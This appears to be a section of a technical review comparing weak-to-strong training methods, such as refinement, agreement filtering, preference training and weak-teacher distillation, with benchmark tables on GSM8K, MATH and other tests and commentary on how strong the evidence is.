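The researchers compared refinement with two other methods on the pirate task, with GPT-4o mini as the student and Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B as the supervisors. In bootstrapping, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the weak answers, then trained GPT-4o mini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. In data doubling, each training question appeared with two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. They used data doubling in place of the confidence loss from the 2023 OpenAI study because they couldn't train the GPT models with a custom loss without access to the weights. The table gives content and style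 scores out of 10 on TruthfulQA.

| Method | Falcon as supervisor | Average of four supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.58 / 5.70 | 7.26 / 7.31 |
| Bootstrapping | 2.88 / 4.49 | 3.77 / 7.31 |
| Data doubling | 6.14 / 3.57 | 6.92 / 3.79 |

On average, refinement and bootstrapping transferred the style equally well, but refinement's content score was nearly twice as high. Data doubling preserved the content but lost about half of the style. On AlpacaEval, refinement also lost some style, with a lower average style score than bootstrapping (5.70 against 6.98) but a higher average content score (8.17 against 5.24).

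Somerstep and colleagues report that the refined students' content scores were close to or above the untrained model's. The style scores again lack a prompted baseline, so the mathematics results are more informative. Refinement raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy above its untrained level on both GSM8K and MATH, but GPT-4o mini gained little.

Refinement has less room to beat few-shot prompting. The student trains on answers that the prompted strong model wrote, so a student that learned them perfectly would score about the same as the prompted model. It would save some computation, because its prompt would no longer need examples. Results from Yang and colleagues fit this. Llama 2 70B scored 56.48% on GSM8K with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt, and 58.61% after training on all the solutions it had written with such a prompt. The 2-point gain is about one standard error.

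Refinement also has the lasting error described earlier, which more training questions can't remove. In the follow-up that proves this, Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the weak outputs only to choose among the strong model's own answers. They sample answers from the strong model, group them into clusters, and fine-tune it only on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. In a persona test with GPT-4o mini, the strong model learned the persona without becoming less accurate. But they assumed that the strong model already produced both the wanted and the unwanted persona, which probably made the clusters easy to separate. The researchers describe the general procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for mathematical reasoning.

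### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues added a filter to refinement, which produced the matched training sets described earlier. They kept only the questions on which the weak supervisor and the prompted strong model reached the same final answer. Two different models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, so agreement suggests that the answer is right, even without an answer key to check against. With Gemma as supervisor, 88% of the answers they kept were correct.

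Besides the students trained on each model's version of these solutions, the researchers trained one on both versions. The table shows the results on GSM8K with Gemma as supervisor, with the filtered students scored after the second round of training. The prompted baseline is 56.48%.

| Training | Score | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 29.04 | −27.44 |
| Filtered, starting from Gemma's text | 45.03 | −11.45 |
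| Filtered, starting from both | 56.03 | −0.45 |
| Filtered, starting from Llama 2 70B's text | 60.12 | +3.64 |
| Filtered, starting from both, then preference training | 64.52 | +8.04 |

The best filtered student scored 31 points higher than the naive one, but 27 of those points only brought it back to the prompted model's score. Its remaining 3.6-point lead is just under two standard errors, and it was the best of several students. The filter alone didn't prevent the loss, because the student that started from Gemma's text still scored 11 points below the prompted model.

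A better prompt achieved about as much as the whole procedure. With more carefully chosen examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B scored 64.06% without any training. The researchers then used that prompt to generate new training solutions, applied the filter, and trained the student on those that remained. The student scored 64.75%, solving only nine more of the 1,319 problems than the prompted model.

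### Training on the supervisor's mistakes

The last row of the table adds a second stage, preference training, which uses the weak solutions that the filter discarded. Preference training takes pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, so a bad solution can be useful as the rejected response.

Yang and colleagues started with the student trained on both kinds of text, although its score was lower than that of the student trained only on Llama 2 70B's text. Its solutions were more varied, and given ten attempts at each problem it solved 85% of them at least once, compared with 80% for the other student. They built the pairs as follows:

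1. The student answers each training question ten times.
2. If at least six of the ten answers agree, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise they drop the question.
3. If the weak supervisor gave the same answer, its solution is the preferred one, and a student solution with a different answer is the rejected one.
4. If the supervisor gave a different answer, its solution is the rejected one, and a student solution with the common answer is the preferred one.

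In the roommates problem, the supervisor's one-line solution ending in 15 becomes the rejected response, and a student solution that doubles first and reaches 25 becomes the preferred one. Naive fine-tuning would teach the student to skip the doubling step, but here the missing step distinguishes the rejected response from the preferred one.

With Gemma as supervisor, this stage raised the score from 56.03% to 64.52%. The model then solved 106 more problems than it did with randomly chosen examples in its prompt, a difference of about four standard errors, but only six more than it did with the carefully chosen examples. So the method clearly avoids the loss, but this experiment doesn't show that it beats the best available prompt.

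The weak solutions did help. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, preference training raised the score from 62.62% to 66.19% when each pair contained a weak solution, but lowered it slightly, to 62.40%, when the student had written both solutions. Each figure comes from a single run.

The method depends on the student's most common answer usually being right, and on harder problems it often isn't. On MATH, the same form of preference training lowered the score by 1.4 to 2.6 points with all three supervisors. A variant called ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Each change amounts to 13 or fewer problems out of 500.

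The result on OlympicArena is more encouraging. Llama 3 70B solved 15.65% of the problems after both stages, compared with 12.46% after naive fine-tuning and 8.63% when prompted with weak examples. The gain over prompting is 22 problems out of 313, or about 2.7 standard errors, and the training used no ground-truth answers. The main weakness is the low prompted baseline, which probably understates what the strong model could do.

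### Two filters without a prompted baseline

Shi and colleagues filter questions by the supervisor's consistency. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the researchers keep the questions on which it mostly gives the same answer. But a strict filter leaves mainly easy questions. Under the strictest setting, the average difficulty on MATH's five-level scale fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The student trained on the kept questions therefore answers the discarded ones, and the researchers add its most consistent answers to the training set. They then train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

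This worked much better than naive fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B rose from 75.2% to 81.5% on GSM8K and from 27.2% to 35.2% on MATH. DeepSeek 67B rose from 62.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 21.8% on MATH. In three of the four cases, the student beat the model trained on correct answers. Such a student may well beat a good prompt too, but the study reports only accuracy and PGR, so the gain over prompting is unknown.

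A second approach uses weak labels only for questions that the strong model can't already answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

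The experiments used science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading comprehension (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA), all turned into two-way classification, with Qwen 14B as the student. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the selective method gave accuracies of 83.3%, 68.6% and 75.1% on the three tasks, compared with 77.9%, 65.9% and 72.0% after naive fine-tuning. The selective method was also more reliable than the confidence loss on BoolQ, where the confidence loss left the student below GPT-2's own score. The results tables give accuracy and PGR but no prompted score for Qwen 14B. On BoolQ, the student was still 21 points below the strong ceiling, so a good prompt could do considerably better.

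The method also needs some correct answers. Lang and colleagues trained the estimate on a separate set of science questions with known answers, and part of the improvement came from this extra training. With Qwen 1.8B as supervisor, training the estimate alongside the main task while still using every weak label produced between a third and three quarters of the full gain.

The estimate also probably wouldn't work for written mathematics. Lang and colleagues measured how often it gave a higher value to a question the model could answer than to one it couldn't, where guessing would score 50%. After training on the science questions, it scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the two reading tasks, but only 48% on GSM8K. Training it on GSM8K raised this to only 69%, and that requires correct answers for the task on which the supervisor is weak.

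### Distillation from a degraded teacher

The methods so far choose or rewrite the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the weak teacher scores each token. The student still learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and the students described earlier mostly finished with scores close to their teachers'.

Nie reports a student that did better than its teacher. The teacher was the Qwen3 0.6B model that aggressive fine-tuning had damaged, so it was the same size as the student and weaker only because of its training.

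| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Damaged teacher | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, most clearly on MMLU. Nie's explanation is that some of the teacher's failures come from starting on a poor line of reasoning. When the student starts the reasoning itself, the teacher's guidance on how to continue may still be useful.

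Compared with the base model, though, the student gained only 1.8 points on GSM8K, which is well within sampling error, and scored lower on the other two tests. The experiment shows that a student can avoid much of its teacher's damage, but not that learning from this teacher was better than not training at all.

In the successful version, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's unfinished answers, and the student trained on them. When Nie used only the teacher's next-token probabilities instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.040. On-policy distillation has worked well with larger models, so this result may be due to the small model or the particular settings.

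### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation (W2S-OPD), a method by Yu and colleagues, changes the target. It takes two small models, one better than the other, and applies the difference between them to the strong model. At each point in the text, the target probabilities are

target = softmax(z_strong + α(z_better − z_worse))

where each z is the list of scores that a model gives to the possible next tokens, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. The student then trains towards this target on its own text.

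The roommates problem shows why this can avoid the loss. Suppose the strong model doubles first 90% of the time, while a small model does so 20% of the time before extra training and 40% afterwards. Plain distillation from the trained small model would pull the strong model down towards 40%. W2S-OPD uses only the small model's improvement. Its odds rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. With α = 1, multiplying the strong model's odds of 9:1 by that factor gives 24:1, so the target is 96%.

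Yu and colleagues tested three sources for the difference, using Qwen3 8B as the student. Before training, the student averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition math problems and 57.6% on three programming tests.

| Source of the difference | Better small model: maths / code | Student after training: maths / code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 / 61.5 | 51.8 / 60.9 |
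| Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B | 14.9 / 54.8 | 23.0 / 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 / 54.8 | 18.4 / 58.7 |

All three beat the student's initial score. The first row has the largest gain, but the 4B model in that row was already far better than the student at mathematics. Plain distillation from the same model reached 46.5% and 58.7%, so most of the mathematics gain didn't depend on the new target.

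The second row is the best example of help from models that were actually weaker. Both small models scored below the student and nobody checked answers during training, yet the student gained 6.0 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. The mathematics score rose on all four tests. The hints in the third row require a correct reference solution, so that version can't be used when the answer is unknown.

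Yu and colleagues took the initial scores from Qwen3 8B's non-thinking mode, in which the model doesn't reason at length before answering, and the gains apply to that mode. Switching on the thinking mode takes no training, so a complete prompted baseline would include it.

They also checked whether training on mathematics affected other abilities, using GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

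| Model | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| 4B teacher after reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student after plain distillation | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student after W2S-OPD | 56.5 | 27.0 |

Plain distillation raised the science score by 15.5 points and lowered the IFBench score by 0.4 points. That drop is too small to strongly support Yu and colleagues' view that the student absorbed the small model's limitations. The 0.7-point gain from W2S-OPD is also weak evidence. Both methods clearly improved on the initial science score, and neither measurably reduced instruction following.

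### Adding a checker

On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), developed by Park and colleagues, trains the student by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks its answers. The weak teacher doesn't set the training target and only affects the size of some updates.

At each token, the checker's reward produces an update g to the student's scores for the possible next tokens. The researchers also calculate a direction d, of length 1, that shows how the teacher's scores at the same point changed during its own reinforcement learning. The new update is

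g + λ(d·g)d

with λ normally set to 0.5. This enlarges the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest alone. If g is (0.6, 0.8) and d is (1, 0), the new update is (0.9, 0.8). If d is (−1, 0), the result is exactly the same. The teacher's change therefore marks a dimension that is probably important, while the checker determines which way to move along it. In practice, the researchers phase in the enlargement gradually where the two directions disagree, because those updates are less reliable early in training.

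The table gives average scores before and after training. The trained scores are averages over five points during training.

| Task | Student before training | Weak teacher | Student, reinforcement learning only | Student, OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic and number puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 41.8 | 55.2 |
| Programming | 27.7 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
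| Visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

OPRD students beat their initial scores by 12 to 50 points, but much of that improvement came from the checker, since reinforcement learning without a teacher also produced large gains. The weak teacher added 3 to 13 points, which is the difference between the last two columns. Because the scores are averaged over the course of training, some of this difference may reflect faster learning rather than a higher final score.

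The teacher's score didn't limit the student's. On one type of logic puzzle, a teacher that solved 29% helped its student reach about 88%. However, the method can't help if all of the student's attempts at a problem receive the same reward, because reinforcement learning then produces no update for the teacher's direction to enlarge.

### Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's correct solutions

Park and colleagues also tested W2SR-P, a much simpler method from the study by Yuan and colleagues. It fine-tunes the student on the weak teacher's written solutions after a checker has removed the wrong ones. The students were 8B Qwen3 models, and the teachers were 4B Qwen3 models. The trained students' scores are again averages over several points in training.

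| Model or method | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Weak teacher | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions (W2SR-P) | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 |
| Self-distillation with a correct teacher solution as a hint | 15.9 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
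| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

Training on a smaller model's outputs clearly worked here. The W2SR-P students beat both their initial scores and their teachers on all three tests. On the two kinds of puzzle, they also beat models trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

Correct solutions don't guarantee a gain, though. In the self-distillation method, the student saw a correct teacher solution as a hint, and training moved its unaided answers towards what it wrote with the hint. Its AIME score fell by almost 10 points, or about three of the 30 problems. Llama 2 70B also stayed 10 points below its prompted score after training on only Gemma's correct solutions.

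The outcomes most likely differ because of how the teacher's ability compared with the student's before training. Gemma scored 25% on GSM8K, less than half the prompted Llama 2 70B's score. The 4B teachers were smaller than their students, but reinforcement learning had made them much better at these tasks than the students were before training.

### What the successful cases have in common

The largest gains came from experiments that had a checker, a teacher and student of similar size from the same model family, and a teacher that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. These conditions usually occurred together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Some are also more likely than others to hold when nobody can check the answers.

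This setting has no checker by definition, but agreement between models and consistency across attempts can partly replace one. They can work well, and the matched GSM8K answers, for example, were 88% accurate. But they work because the models are usually right when they agree. When both models make the same mistake, filtering by agreement would keep that mistake in the training data, and without a checker nobody would notice.

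A small gap in ability is also unlikely in the situation that motivates this research, where people supervise a system far more capable than themselves. It is more likely when a developer uses one generation of models to train the next. The older model may be smaller but better trained, as the 4B teachers were, so the newer model may be able to learn from it. When the supervisor was worse than the prompted student, the best results came from using the supervisor's text as examples in a prompt or as mistakes to avoid.

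Some methods depend more than others on the two models belonging to the same family. Mistral 7B's solutions were good training data for Llama 2 70B, although the models came from different developers. W2S-OPD and OPRD combine the models' scores for individual tokens, so in their basic form they need a shared vocabulary. An older model can supply those scores, but a person who can write a solution still can't give a probability for every possible next token, so neither method transfers directly to human supervision.

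Weak outputs are most likely to help on a task without a checker when the weak model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A small model can learn on problems with known answers and then supervise a student on problems without them. The GPQA-Diamond result offers some support, because the teacher's reinforcement learning and the student's distillation used only mathematics, yet the student's science score rose from 38.9% to 54.4%. The science questions do have known answers, however, which Yu and colleagues used to measure the gain.
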